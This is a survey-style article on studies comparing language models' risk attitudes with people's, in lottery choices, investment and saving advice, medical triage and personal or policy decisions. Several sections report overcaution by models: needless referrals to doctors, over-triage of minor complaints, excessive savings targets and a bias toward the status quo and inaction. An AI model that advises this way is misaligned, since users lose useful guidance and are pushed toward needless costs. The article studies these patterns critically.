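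A low correlation does not show in which direction a participant departs from expected value. Conversational models could be too cautious or just inconsistent, and they did change their choices when the researchers reordered the options. Ge and colleagues also fitted utility curves to the choices, using a parameter that is 1 for risk neutrality and lower for risk aversion. In their preferred version, people scored 0.87 and most of the leading models scored about the same. In another version that fitted the data about equally well, people scored 0.04, which is extreme risk aversion. The study therefore shows that reasoning models stay closer to expected value than people do, but not that conversational models are more cautious than people.

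Training seems to explain part of the difference. Ge and colleagues compared versions of the same models, all with public parameters. A version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 trained for mathematics chose much more like the expected-value player than the ordinary assistant version did. Other pairs showed the same pattern, so reasoning training probably has an effect separate from differences between companies.

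OpenAI's models have also moved toward risk neutrality over time. Mikaelson and colleagues had successive versions choose between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a range of sure amounts. GPT-4.1 switched to the sure amount at 7.57 tokens, which corresponds to an r of about 0.29. GPT-5.1 switched at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, as close to risk neutrality as the test could measure. Older versions also came closer to neutrality when the researchers asked them to reason before answering or showed them all the sure amounts together. Both changes make it easier to calculate and compare expected values, and the researchers suspect that newer models simply do the calculation.

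Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between two investment portfolios using a single token, which gave them no chance to calculate. All twelve were risk-averse, though to very different degrees. For example, if a portfolio returns 10% on average with a standard deviation of 20%, the least risk-averse model, Qwen3 8B, would need an average return of about 11.7% to accept a standard deviation of 30%, while the most risk-averse, Ministral 3 8B, would need about 18.4%. The experiment had no human participants, so it cannot show whether any of the models were more cautious than people.

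In *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, Hartley, Hamill and colleagues (2025) compared several models with human baselines and concluded that most of the models were risk-neutral.

Not all newer models are risk-neutral. Claude Opus 5 remained somewhat risk-averse, and several models became more cautious as the sums grew. Mikaelson and colleagues offered gambles that paid either half or one and a half times their average payout, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. The largest gamble was an even chance of $5 million or $15 million.

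| Model | Sure sum worth as much as the gamble | Approximate r |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9.2 million | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $8.5 million | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $8.5 million | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $7.6 million | 1.9 |

The coefficients again assume no other wealth. Mikaelson and colleagues had no human participants either, but it is hard to call these models overly cautious. Three of the four would choose this gamble over a certain $8 million, which few people with ordinary savings would do.

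### Answering as a particular investor

Financial firms often measure a client's risk attitude with a questionnaire. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, told three models to imagine being an individual investor and gave each a questionnaire from the broker Charles Schwab 100 times. GPT-4o's average risk score was 24.7, which is "moderately aggressive" on Schwab's scale. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 20.0 and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 19.7, which are both moderate.

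Cho and colleagues used the same version of GPT-4o that had bet more cautiously than the students in Xi'an. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had bet the most cautiously in that game, took an average amount of risk as an investor in their study. A model's risk attitude in one task is a poor guide to its attitude in another, much as people's results on different risk tests agree only loosely.

The questionnaire scores do not show how the models compare with people, since the study had no human respondents. In addition, two of the five risk questions are about what the investor knows about investing and which investments they have owned. A model has owned none, so it has to invent an answer, and claiming more experience raises its risk score.

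Describing the investor changed the scores a great deal. GPT-4o scored 29.9 as a person in their twenties and 19.9 as one in their fifties. It scored 13.2 as a person of below-average wealth and 29.6 as one of above-average wealth. These differences are in plausible directions, but a good adviser also needs to get their size right.

Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested this kind of adjustment with 400 invented people, half of them women. Two small models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, read a description of each person and labelled them risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. Llama called 94.5% of the women risk-averse but only 24.5% of the men, and OLMo's labels showed a similar gap.

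Real differences between the sexes are far smaller than in Llama's labels. If the labels were accurate, a random man would be more willing to take risks than a random woman about 85% of the time, counting ties as half. In the Global Preference Survey, the figure is about 55%. Some of the exaggeration comes from the label format, because a model that assigns each woman a slightly better than even chance of being risk-averse will label nearly all of them risk-averse.

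When Liu and colleagues had the models invest $10 in the role of each person, the gap was smaller. Llama put an average of $6.33 into shares as a man and $5.11 as a woman. When the models compared a gamble with a list of guaranteed amounts, the differences by sex and age almost vanished. The same model could therefore stereotype a user in one format but not in another. Li and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's betting hardly changed when they gave it a different age, sex or even appetite for risk.

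*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes another game, a race to develop AI, in which the models' instructions gave them a risk-averse or risk-seeking character. It reports that these labels strongly affected play in the three models with the most careful analysis. Human players had first chosen from Eckel and Grossman's menu of gambles, and their choices predicted almost nothing about how they played the race. Telling a model that a user is risk-averse may therefore make its behaviour more uniformly cautious than that of real people who fit the description.

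### What could distort the comparisons

The measured differences between models and people are often no larger than the effects of how the choices are presented. Claude Opus 5's switch point moved by 1.46 tokens depending on whether Mikaelson and colleagues showed it the sure amounts together or separately, and by 0.95 tokens depending on which option came first. When choosing for itself, it departed from risk neutrality by only about 0.4 tokens on average. Neither change affected GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6.

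The language of the prompt also affected GPT-4o's answers. When Song and colleagues translated their instructions from English into Chinese, the model's coefficient for Nanjing rose from 0.36 to 0.95. This moved it further from the real respondents' average of 0.13, even though most of them had answered in Chinese.

A model may also repeat the typical human answer from a famous experiment without evaluating the gamble. The Nanjing survey used exactly the payoffs from Holt and Laury's lottery list, which economists have reprinted and discussed for two decades, so a model could have learned the answer from their papers. Both of Song and colleagues' models came closest to people in Nanjing, which fits this explanation, but GPT-4o's large shift in Chinese suggests that it was not simply repeating memorised answers. Li and colleagues reworded their tasks and changed the payoffs to prevent memorisation,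 and Ge and colleagues wrote new gambles.

Another difference is that people may play for money, while a model cannot spend its winnings. The students in Xi'an earned more for higher scores. Holt and Laury's participants became more cautious as real prizes grew, so payment may have made the students more careful and the models seem bolder by comparison. Mikaelson and colleagues tried to give tokens value by telling models that the tokens would determine a person's winnings, or an AI system's computing power or future behaviour. Of the 20 reliable changes in the models' choices, 18 were towards the sure amount. These stakes were only described in a sentence of the prompt, so the result does not show how models would behave if the consequences were real.

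Finally, researchers usually drop answers they cannot score. Ge and colleagues calculated choice rates from valid answers alone, and Sun and colleagues excluded trials without a readable danger rating. If a model tends to refuse when the risky option looks dangerous, dropping its refusals makes it appear to take more risk than it does. The strict reply formats in these experiments also discourage hedging, whereas a user who asks whether to put her savings into shares may get a list of considerations and a suggestion to see a financial adviser.

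## Is models' advice about money more cautious than people's own choices?

Chatbots' advice on investing is usually bolder than people's own choices. Most people would hold more stocks than they do now if they followed it. The advice is more cautious on saving. People who followed it would build larger reserves than they have now and spend them more slowly than economic theory recommends.

The most realistic evidence comes from questions that ordinary people wrote. For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances to a chatbot and ask it how much to spend over the coming year and how to divide their savings between stocks and safer options. The researchers kept 952 sets of questions and used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to answer them. A second model turned the answers into dollar amounts.

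Savings build up over decades, so the researchers also simulated 1,000 lives from age 22, with realistic wages, job losses and stock returns. Every year, each simulated person asked GPT-5.2 a question that someone of similar age, income and employment status had written, with the figures changed to match, and then followed its advice. One 26-year-old took home $62,223 and wanted to enjoy life more without sacrificing savings. GPT-5.2 suggested an emergency fund, automatic investing and a separate account for fun. The second model converted this advice into $12,445 for stock funds, $5,400 for cash or bonds, and $44,378 to spend.

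The table compares the respondents' real finances with the simulated ones.

| | Respondents now | Simulated people who follow the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Own any stocks | About two-thirds | Nearly everyone |
| Average share of savings in stocks | About 30% | About 65% |
| Change with age | Roughly flat, rising slightly until 55 | Rises at first, then falls after about 45 |
| Savings under $10,000 | More than 20% of every age group | Almost nobody after 30 |

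The simulated people also held nearly all their stocks in diversified funds. Those who bought individual stocks or assets such as gold and crypto put only 2–3% of their savings into each kind.

A single conversation would change much less. When the researchers applied one round of advice to the respondents' actual finances, the average share in stocks rose by about 5 percentage points. GPT-5.2's advice was mostly about where to put new savings and seldom about rearranging existing ones. The task also had respondents ask specifically about stocks, which may have encouraged stock ownership, so a user who asks what to do with a spare $5,000 might get a different answer.

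### What economic theory recommends

Life-cycle theory is economists' standard account of how people should save and invest. A person saves while she earns and draws on her savings in retirement or after losing a job, to keep her spending steady when her income changes. Her future wages count as part of her wealth, and because wages are usually steadier than stock prices, they work like a safe investment. Most of a young worker's wealth is in future wages, so she can take the risk of keeping her savings mainly in stocks, then move out of them as retirement approaches.

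In the simplest version, which the economist Robert Merton developed, the best share of total wealth to hold in stocks is

average return above safe assets ÷ (r × variance of stock returns),

where r is the CRRA coefficient. Choukhmane and colleagues assumed that stocks return 6.4 percentage points a year more than safe assets, with a standard deviation of 20%. They found that an r of 5.3 best explained GPT-5.2's advice. The formula then gives 0.064 ÷ (5.3 × 0.04), or about 30% of total wealth.

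Suppose a 30-year-old has $50,000 in savings and future wages worth $950,000 today. If the target is to hold 30% of total wealth in stocks, she needs $300,000 in stocks, far more than she has saved, so she should put all her savings into them. With the same target, a 60-year-old with $600,000 in savings and $300,000 in future wages and pension should hold about $270,000 in stocks, or 45% of savings.

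GPT-5.2's advice roughly fits the theory after age 45. Between 25 and 45, it recommends holding less in stocks than the theory does, partly because it tells people to fill an emergency fund first. Its advice to young adults is therefore bolder than what most people do and more cautious than the theory. However, the theory may overstate how much risk the young should take, because wages are less like a safe investment if recessions tend to lower wages and stock prices together.

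The r of 5.3 isn't directly comparable with the lottery estimates, most of which were below 2 for both people and models, because those estimates ignored all other wealth and the life-cycle model counts all of it. With an r of 1, people following Merton's formula would borrow to put 160% of their wealth into stocks. Hardly anyone does this, so by that standard both the advice and people's own portfolios are very cautious.

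### Saving too much and spending too little

The advice about saving departs further from the theory. Choukhmane and colleagues could fit GPT-5.2's recommendations only by assuming that people value spending next year about 3% more than the same spending today, whereas economists normally assume that people value spending today more.

More than 98% of the retirement withdrawals GPT-5.2 recommended were at or below 4% of savings, while the theory almost always implied larger ones. *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* (Peat, 2026) reports a University of Georgia study in which all seven chatbots gave the same 4% figure, a traditional rule of thumb among financial planners. Under this rule, a 65-year-old with $1 million could spend $40,000 in the first year. If she kept everything in safe savings that earned 2% above inflation, she could spend about $50,000 every year until she was 90.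 The lower figure protects her if she lives longer or her investments do badly, but it means spending about a fifth less.

Advice about emergency funds shows the same caution. About 84% of GPT-5.2's answers discussed keeping money within easy reach, although only 6% of respondents had brought it up. Yet when simulated people lost their jobs and about half their income, the advice had them cut spending by about half too, even though many had enough savings to avoid it. Under the theory, their spending would barely have fallen, because emergency funds are meant to cover such losses.

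Some of this caution comes from vague questions. The researchers wrote a more detailed prompt that described the person's finances, stated the expected returns and told the model to act as a financial adviser trained in life-cycle planning. With this prompt, the implied patience fell to a normal level and spending dropped less after a job loss, but the advice on stocks hardly changed. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that high savings targets could also be a form of paternalism. People often save less than an adviser tells them to, so someone who gets only halfway to a target that is too high may still save about the right amount.

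### Models compared with professionals and with each other

Studies that compare models with professional advisers find that the models are more cautious. *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (King's Business School, 2026) describes an experiment in which 190 professional advisers and nine models chose among seven portfolios for the same ten fictional wealthy clients. Most models recommended safer portfolios than the advisers did, but some newer models recommended riskier ones, and one version of GPT-5.2 closely matched the advisers.

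The researchers estimated that £100,000 would grow over 20 years to £230,700 if invested as the advisers recommended on average, and to £189,100 if invested as the most cautious model recommended. But a typical adviser's fee of 1% a year would reduce the £230,700 to £190,300. A client who pays an adviser may therefore take more risk and end up with about the same money, much as the Canadian advisers' clients did.

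The researchers also concluded that the models' caution added little safety, but this depends heavily on their assumptions about the portfolios. In an earlier version of the study, *Financial advice behavior*, Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025) assumed that each step towards a safer portfolio reduced returns by about 1 percentage point a year and long-term volatility by only about 0.35 points. Moving from the riskiest of the seven portfolios to the safest would then reduce annual returns by about 6 points and volatility by about 2, so almost any cautious recommendation would look like a mistake.

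Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*. They asked 32 models to build portfolios for 64 investors who differed in risk preference, country, experience and other respects. The models generally took these differences into account, and their portfolios would have performed about as well in the past as professionally managed ones. But past performance cannot show whether each investor was taking the right amount of risk, because a risky portfolio does well whenever stocks do.

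The advice can also depend on which chatbot a user asks. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) gave GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 the same 1,000 investor profiles and had them choose between portfolios with 30%, 60% or 90% in stocks. None refused, but they differed significantly in how willing they were to recommend risk. *One Advisor for the Whole World?* posed one portfolio problem to leading models in 21 countries, in each country's language. The advice depended on the model and hardly at all on the country, even though the models' explanations mentioned local conditions.

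A portfolio can also be riskier than its share in stocks suggests. In *Biased echoes*, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann compared portfolios from older chatbots, including ChatGPT 3.5, with a fund that tracks the world stock market. The chatbots' portfolios leaned more towards American companies, popular industries and recent winners, and cost more in fees. An investor who follows such advice takes extra risk without any reason to expect a higher return. GPT-5.2's preference for diversified funds suggests that newer models give such advice less often.

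### How one answer can decide the portfolio

The advice varies most with what users say about their willingness to take risks, and averages hide this variation. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) examined how often people change what they say. An American survey asked 3,712 people in 2007 and again in 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take, with four possible answers from "substantial" risks to none. In 2009, 41% chose a different answer, and 7.5% moved by at least two levels.

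The average answer barely changed between the two interviews, although the financial crisis came between them and must have changed some people's minds. People also change their answers when there is no crisis between interviews. In one such study, in Berlin, a third of participants moved by two or more points on a scale from 0 to 10 within six months.

Bakshi and colleagues then described 800 of the American households to seven models and asked what percentage of each household's financial assets should be in stocks. They asked once with the person's 2007 answer about risk and once with the 2009 answer, keeping every other fact the same. Across all households, including those whose answer stayed the same, the recommended share moved by an average of 10 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. Among households whose answer changed, it moved by 24 to 35 points. Repeating an identical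 prompt moved it by only about 1 to 4 points, so randomness in the models' replies explains little of the change.

The models' advice varies much more with stated risk tolerance than people's own portfolios do. Households one level apart on the four-level question differ by about 10 percentage points in the share they hold in stocks, while the models' recommendations for them differ by 20 to 28 points. In a further test on 100 households, the researchers tried every answer on a 0–10 scale. Based on what similar people hold, these households would be expected to have between 26% and 37% in stocks whatever answer they gave. The models' recommended share rose by 48 to 72 points from the bottom of the scale to the top. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks to anyone who answered 0, regardless of age or wealth.

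Models' advice is therefore more cautious than people's own choices when the user claims to dislike risk, and bolder when the user claims to like it. This does not make the advice wrong, because many people never get round to adjusting their investments. But the advice depends heavily on what users say about their attitude to risk, and four in ten people may change their answer.

Statisticians have a standard way to discount an unreliable answer. The adviser predicts the person's attitude from facts such as age and wealth, then moves only part of the way from that prediction to the stated answer. The fraction to move is

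λ = (ρ − R²) ÷ (1 − R²),

where ρ is the reliability of the answer and R² is the share of the variation in answers that the facts predict. In the American survey, ρ was 0.47 and R² was 0.21, so λ is about 0.33. A one-level change in the answer should then change the adviser's estimate by only a third of a level.

By this standard, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as it should have. But the calculation treats every changed answer as noise, and some people really had changed their minds. It also relies on how the models responded when the researchers told them the answers were very reliable, which may not show how much weight the models would give to a person's true attitude. If the answer's reliability were as high as 0.8, six of the seven models would still overreact, but only by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5.

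### When the middle is too bold

Bakshi and colleagues added a line to the prompt warning the model that about four in ten people change their answer within a couple of years. The advice became steadier for most models, but it also moved towards a generic middle portfolio. The average recommended share in stocks rose from 4% to 22% for clients who had said they were unwilling to take any financial risk, and fell by 6 to 8 percentage points for clients at the two highest levels of risk tolerance.

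A developer who wanted to make advice safer by steering everyone towards a moderate portfolio would have the same problem, because the adviser cannot tell from one answer whether a client truly cannot stand losses or ticked the wrong box. Putting 22% in stocks overrides a clear preference in the first case but is a welcome correction in the second.

Asking the client worked much better. In a scripted test, each client gave a new answer one level away from an earlier one. When the models gave advice immediately, the change moved the recommended share in stocks by an average of 33.5 percentage points. When the client was first asked a fixed question and replied that the new answer was a mistake, the recommendation moved by only 1.9 points. If the client instead confirmed the change, the models followed it fully. Real clients may reply more vaguely, and a chatbot would have to ask the question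 without a script.

### Willingness and capacity

A question about risk tolerance measures a person's willingness to take risk. Capacity for risk is how large a loss the person could bear without serious harm, which depends on income, savings, debts and how soon they need the money. A 28-year-old with a secure job and no debts may have a high capacity for risk but little willingness to take it. A 64-year-old who will live on his savings from next year may be willing to take more risk than he can bear. Rules on the suitability of financial advice require advisers to consider both willingness and capacity.

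*One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) tested whether models do so. The researchers invented 1,000 clients with characteristics such as age, income, debts and time horizon that varied almost independently. GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4 then chose investments for each client from a list of 20. The researchers fitted simple statistical models to predict these choices from the clients' characteristics and calculated how much each characteristic contributed to the predictions.

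Stated risk tolerance accounted for 88% of the predictive weight for GPT-4o's recommendations on stocks, and for between 54% and 69% for the GPT-5.4 models. Income mattered little. Ross and Lo use the term "heuristic collapse" for this pattern, in which a decision that should depend on many facts depends on only one or two. Having the models search the web first slightly reduced the weight on risk tolerance for three of them but raised it from 54% to 63% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

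These percentages depend on the clients the researchers invented. If the clients' stated risk tolerance had varied less, it would have explained less of the advice. Other studies differ on how much client information models neglect. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* found that the time horizon strongly affected recommendations too, while *One Advisor for the Whole World?* found that models failed to use a household's assets and debts even when the prompt stated them.

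Relying heavily on stated risk tolerance is also not clearly a fault. Ross and Lo report that Fieberg and colleagues saw the same pattern and considered it broadly appropriate. An adviser has reason to follow a client's willingness to take risk, because only she can say how much she minds a loss, but also to consider her capacity, because she may not know how much a loss would hurt her. The 64-year-old may call himself aggressive without realising that a crash next year would cut his income for life, so an adviser has good reason to recommend less risk than he asks for. The 28-year-old's large capacity is a weaker reason to push her into stocks against her wishes, but an adviser should at least tell her what her caution is likely to cost.

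Models may also infer a user's willingness to take risk when the user has not stated it. Choukhmane and colleagues added either "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to questions that did not reveal the writer's sex. The female label lowered the recommended share in diversified stock funds by about half a percentage point in a single year. The content of women's questions lowered it by a further point, because women asked less about stocks and more about debt and safe savings. In the lifetime simulation, women's questions led to about 4% less wealth at age 60 than men's. Fieberg and colleagues found no evidence of gender discrimination in their tests.

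### What it costs to hold 40% in stocks instead of 80%

Suppose a 30-year-old has $10,000 that she will not need until she is 65. A cautious adviser tells her to keep 40% of it in stocks, and a bolder one says 80%. Assume, in line with the life-cycle model above, that safe savings earn 2% a year after inflation and that stocks earn 8.4% on average with a standard deviation of 20%. Also assume that returns are independent from year to year, that she restores the original split every year, and that there are no fees or taxes. The table shows roughly what she would have at 65, in today's dollars.

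| Outcome at age 65 | 40% in stocks | 80% in stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Average | $47,600 | $111,000 |
| Median (half of outcomes are worse) | $43,000 | $75,500 |
| One in ten outcomes is worse than | $24,100 | $24,500 |
| One in twenty outcomes is worse than | $20,400 | $17,800 |
| Average of the worst 5% of outcomes | $17,100 | $12,900 |

A few very lucky outcomes raise the average, which makes the bold portfolio look better than it is. The median is a better guide to what she can expect, and it is still 75% higher with 80% in stocks. The bold portfolio ends up behind the cautious one only about 9% of the time, but she may then be thousands of dollars worse off at an age when she can no longer earn the money back.

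The bold portfolio's value also fluctuates more. In a year when stocks fall by 40%, she loses about 32% of her savings with the bold portfolio and 15% with the cautious one. If she would panic and sell after a loss that large, the figures for the bold portfolio do not apply to her.

Whether the cautious advice is a mistake depends on her risk aversion. With an r of 1, the cautious portfolio is worth as much to her as a sure $43,000 at age 65, and the bold one as much as a sure $75,500. Following the advice to hold 40% would cost her the equivalent of $32,500. With an r of 5 and nothing else to live on, the cautious portfolio is worth $28,600 to her and the bold one only $16,100, so the same advice would serve her much better. She would be indifferent between the two portfolios at an r of about 3. Her future wages and pension would make the bold portfolio more attractive at any r, because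 she could fall back on them if it did badly.

The result also depends on the assumed return on stocks, which is based on US returns from 1925 to 2006. If stocks beat safe savings by only 3 percentage points a year, the medians are $27,100 for the cautious portfolio and $30,100 for the bold one. The cautious portfolio would then be better for anyone with an r above about 1.3 and no other wealth.

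## Is models' advice about health and personal decisions too cautious?

Models often advise people with minor complaints to see a doctor they don't need, but they also understate the urgency of some serious cases. On personal and policy decisions, they tend to favour the status quo or inaction, which is sometimes the riskier choice even though it can look cautious.

### How many needless trips are worth making?

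Over-triage and under-triage rarely do equal harm. Suppose a user has chest pain and asks whether to go to an emergency department. If nothing is seriously wrong, the trip costs her an evening and perhaps some money, which we can count as a loss of 1. If it is an emergency, staying at home leaves her much worse off than going would, which we can count as a loss of 99. When the probability of an emergency is p, staying costs her 99p on average and going costs her 1 − p. The two are equal when

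p = 1 ÷ (1 + 99) = 1%.

She should go if the probability is above 1%, even though about 99 of every 100 people who go at a 1% risk will turn out not to have needed to. A good doctor will therefore over-triage far more often than under-triage, even if the doctor is not risk-averse and gives harm no extra weight.

Advice is too cautious when the adviser's threshold is lower than the patient's. An adviser who counts a missed emergency as twice as bad as she does would tell her to go at a probability of about 0.5%, and a developer worried about lawsuits over health advice might want that lower threshold. The right threshold also differs between patients. If a large bill made a needless trip five times as bad for her, she should go only if the probability is above about 4.8%.

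### What triage tests have found

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it at Mount Sinai in New York with 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had called the symptoms harmless. The chatbot had to recommend monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, or going to the emergency department. Three physicians set the correct answers, and for half the cases they accepted only one of these four options.

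In those cases, ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 answers, recommending that the patient see a doctor within 24–48 hours. It over-triaged non-urgent complaints in 83 of 128 answers, usually by recommending a routine appointment and never by recommending the emergency department. It did better on the cases between these extremes, where 93% of its answers were correct for semi-urgent cases and 77% for urgent ones.

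The chatbot missed half the emergencies, so it was not uniformly over-cautious. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that it drifts towards the middle of the urgency scale, which would make it overstate the urgency of mild cases and understate that of emergencies. In the half of the cases where the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels, it chose the less urgent one 61% of the time.

Much of the over-triage also seems to come from missing information. The chatbot over-triaged 34% of the time when the non-urgent cases included test results, compared with 95% when they listed only symptoms and history. In 13 of 16 answers, it advised a man with a sore throat to see a doctor, but it never did so once he reported a negative test for strep, a bacterial infection. Without the test result, it may have assigned a higher probability to a serious cause, in which case its attitude to risk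 was the same both times.

The emergency figure comes from only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), each described with and without test results. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test on stroke, meningitis and two other textbook emergencies, the chatbot made no such errors in 128 answers.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models on the same emergency cases. With the original prompt, which required a letter from A to D, the models recommended less urgent care than the patient needed 17% of the time. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models reply freely, the rate rose to 50%. When the models had to answer the rewritten cases with one letter, it was 21%.

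Every free-text answer that counted as a miss told the patient to be seen the same day. Most answers to these cases also named signs that should send the patient straight to the emergency department, such as a high glucose reading. A physician reviewed a sample of the models' free-text answers across all kinds of cases and rated 20 of 23 as safe. The physician also disagreed that the asthma case required the emergency department. The 52% rate is therefore weak evidence that models in general are reckless about emergencies, although Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself.

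Other tests have found much more over-triage than under-triage. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) took 45 cases from people who had described their symptoms in an online community. They asked 22 OpenAI models ten times per case to choose between emergency care, a non-urgent doctor's visit and self-care. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (November 2026) covered questions about breathing problems and found over-triage and under-triage closer to balance. The table gives results from both studies.

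| Cases | Model | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online community | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 of 450 | 247 of 450 |
| Online community | o4-mini-high | 44 of 450 | 96 of 450 |
| Online community | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 1 of 450 | 216 of 450 |
| Breathing problems | ChatGPT-5.5 | 7 of 150 | 8 of 150 |
| Breathing problems | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14 of 150 | 10 of 150 |
| Breathing problems | Grok 4.1 | 20 of 150 | 11 of 150 |

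Grok 4.1 made more errors of both kinds than ChatGPT-5.5, which suggests it is worse at judging urgency. The difference between OpenAI's o4-mini-high and GPT-5.2 looks more like a difference in caution. GPT-5.2 made 43 fewer under-triage errors than o4-mini-high but 120 more over-triage errors. If all errors of the same kind are equally bad, GPT-5.2's advice is better for patients when an under-triage error is at least 2.8 times as bad as an over-triage error.

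For a missed emergency, the ratio is surely higher than that. But o4-mini-high recognised both emergencies in the set every time. In its under-triage errors, it told people to wait and see when they should have seen a doctor fairly soon, and the delay may have done little harm to many of them. GPT-5.2's caution could therefore be right for some patients and excessive for others.

Kopka and colleagues object that a model which almost always recommends seeing a doctor doesn't help users decide whether to go. GPT-5.2 recommended self-care in only about 1% of the cases that called for it. Needless visits also crowd emergency departments, which can harm other patients, and constant referrals may make some users more anxious about their health.

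The wording of the prompt also affects how cautious the advice is. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, models recognised 13% of self-care cases with a standard prompt and 30% with one that imitated how people reason about such decisions. Across the prompts, 88% of all errors were still over-triage, meaning that the models recommended more urgent care than was needed.

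### Compared with nurses and with patients

The studies by Ramaswamy and Kopka had physicians set the correct answers but did not measure how often other clinicians would have made the same errors. Clinicians often disagree. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* covered about 1,500 patients in a children's emergency setting. Nurses chose the same urgency level as physicians in 53% of cases, GPT-4o in 76% and Grok 3 in 47%. Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked their physician about 15 disputed answers, and the physician's view fell within the benchmark's accepted range on only six. Some of what these studies count as excessive or insufficient caution is disagreement among doctors.

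People without medical training are cautious about minor complaints even before they consult a chatbot. In a randomised trial described in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, participants first judged cases on their own and recognised only about 16% of those suitable for self-care. After using ChatGPT, they recognised 8%. Participants who used Ada, a symptom-checking app, improved from 13% to 37%. Participants recognised 68% of emergencies before using ChatGPT and 91% afterwards, but there were so few emergency cases that chance could explain the rise.

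In this trial, ChatGPT made people even more cautious about minor complaints. Ada's result suggests that software can make people less cautious without making them miss more emergencies, but the trial included too few emergencies to establish this.

### Fewer disclaimers, but plenty of referrals

A disclaimer that the chatbot is not a doctor is different from a referral to one. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, searched models' answers to 500 medical questions for disclaimers. The share of answers with one fell from about 26% for models from 2022 to about 1% for models from 2025. This suggests that chatbots have become less cautious in at least this respect.

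Referrals to professionals remained common. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 on 227 questions from real patients. About 97% of the 908 answers told the patient to see a professional, in some cases only if the symptoms persisted or got worse. Two raters had classed a third of the questions as low-urgency, meaning that online advice was enough at first. Even if all the answers without a referral were to these questions, about 90% of the answers to them included one. The referrals were firmer, though, for more urgent questions.

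Disclaimer rates also depend heavily on the task and on what researchers count. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of answers about low back pain, found disclaimers in 83% of answers to written questions but 28% of answers about images. ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet included disclaimers in all of their answers to written questions and none of their answers about images.

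A falling disclaimer rate is weak evidence about models' attitude to risk, because a chatbot could tell every user with a headache to go to hospital without mentioning that it isn't a doctor.

### Favouring the present arrangement

Outside medicine, keeping things as they are often seems like the cautious choice. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) describes a study that tested 11 models with nearly 55,000 prompts about decisions that affect the climate, including which car to buy, what to cook, how to heat a home and which policies to adopt. The clearest result came from the policy questions, where the models said to proceed with 70% of plans already in place but only 34% of new ones.

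This is status quo bias, a preference for the present arrangement over an equally good or better change. It can occur without risk aversion, and the two sometimes lead to opposite advice. Suppose the woman deciding about the start-up already works there, with an even chance of earning £80,000 or £20,000, and is offered a secure job at £40,000. A risk-averse adviser would tell her to take the secure job, just as he would have told her to keep it when she had it. An adviser with status quo bias would tell her to stay at the start-up, although he would have told her not to join it when she had the secure job. Similarly, someone who holds all her savings in her employer's shares would reduce her risk by selling some, but an adviser with status quo bias would discourage her from selling.

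Some preference for existing plans is reasonable, because a plan that has been in place for a while without obvious disaster has some evidence in its favour, and replacing it takes time and money. The 36-point gap includes this reasonable preference, so it overstates the bias by that amount.

The study also compared the models' advice on cars with what people buy. The models were more likely to recommend an electric car to someone in Norway, where most buyers choose one, than to someone in Canada. But in both countries they recommended electric cars less often than people bought them, so the advice is too conservative if judged by what people actually do. This may be partly because models learn from text written before their release, while electric cars' share of sales has been growing. The advice could therefore reflect what was common a few years ago rather than an aversion to change or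 risk.

### Omission bias and the word "no"

The most detailed experiments on models' personal advice concern moral dilemmas. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. In the first of its four studies, the models and a representative sample of 285 Americans answered 22 dilemmas. Dolan (2025) explains in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that 13 of these dilemmas, such as whether to permit medically assisted suicide, set the best overall outcome against a moral rule. The other nine, such as whether to save water during a drought, set self-interest against the common good.

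In the 13 moral dilemmas, the models showed a stronger omission bias than people did, usually endorsing inaction whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule. In the other nine, they chose the altruistic option more often than people did.

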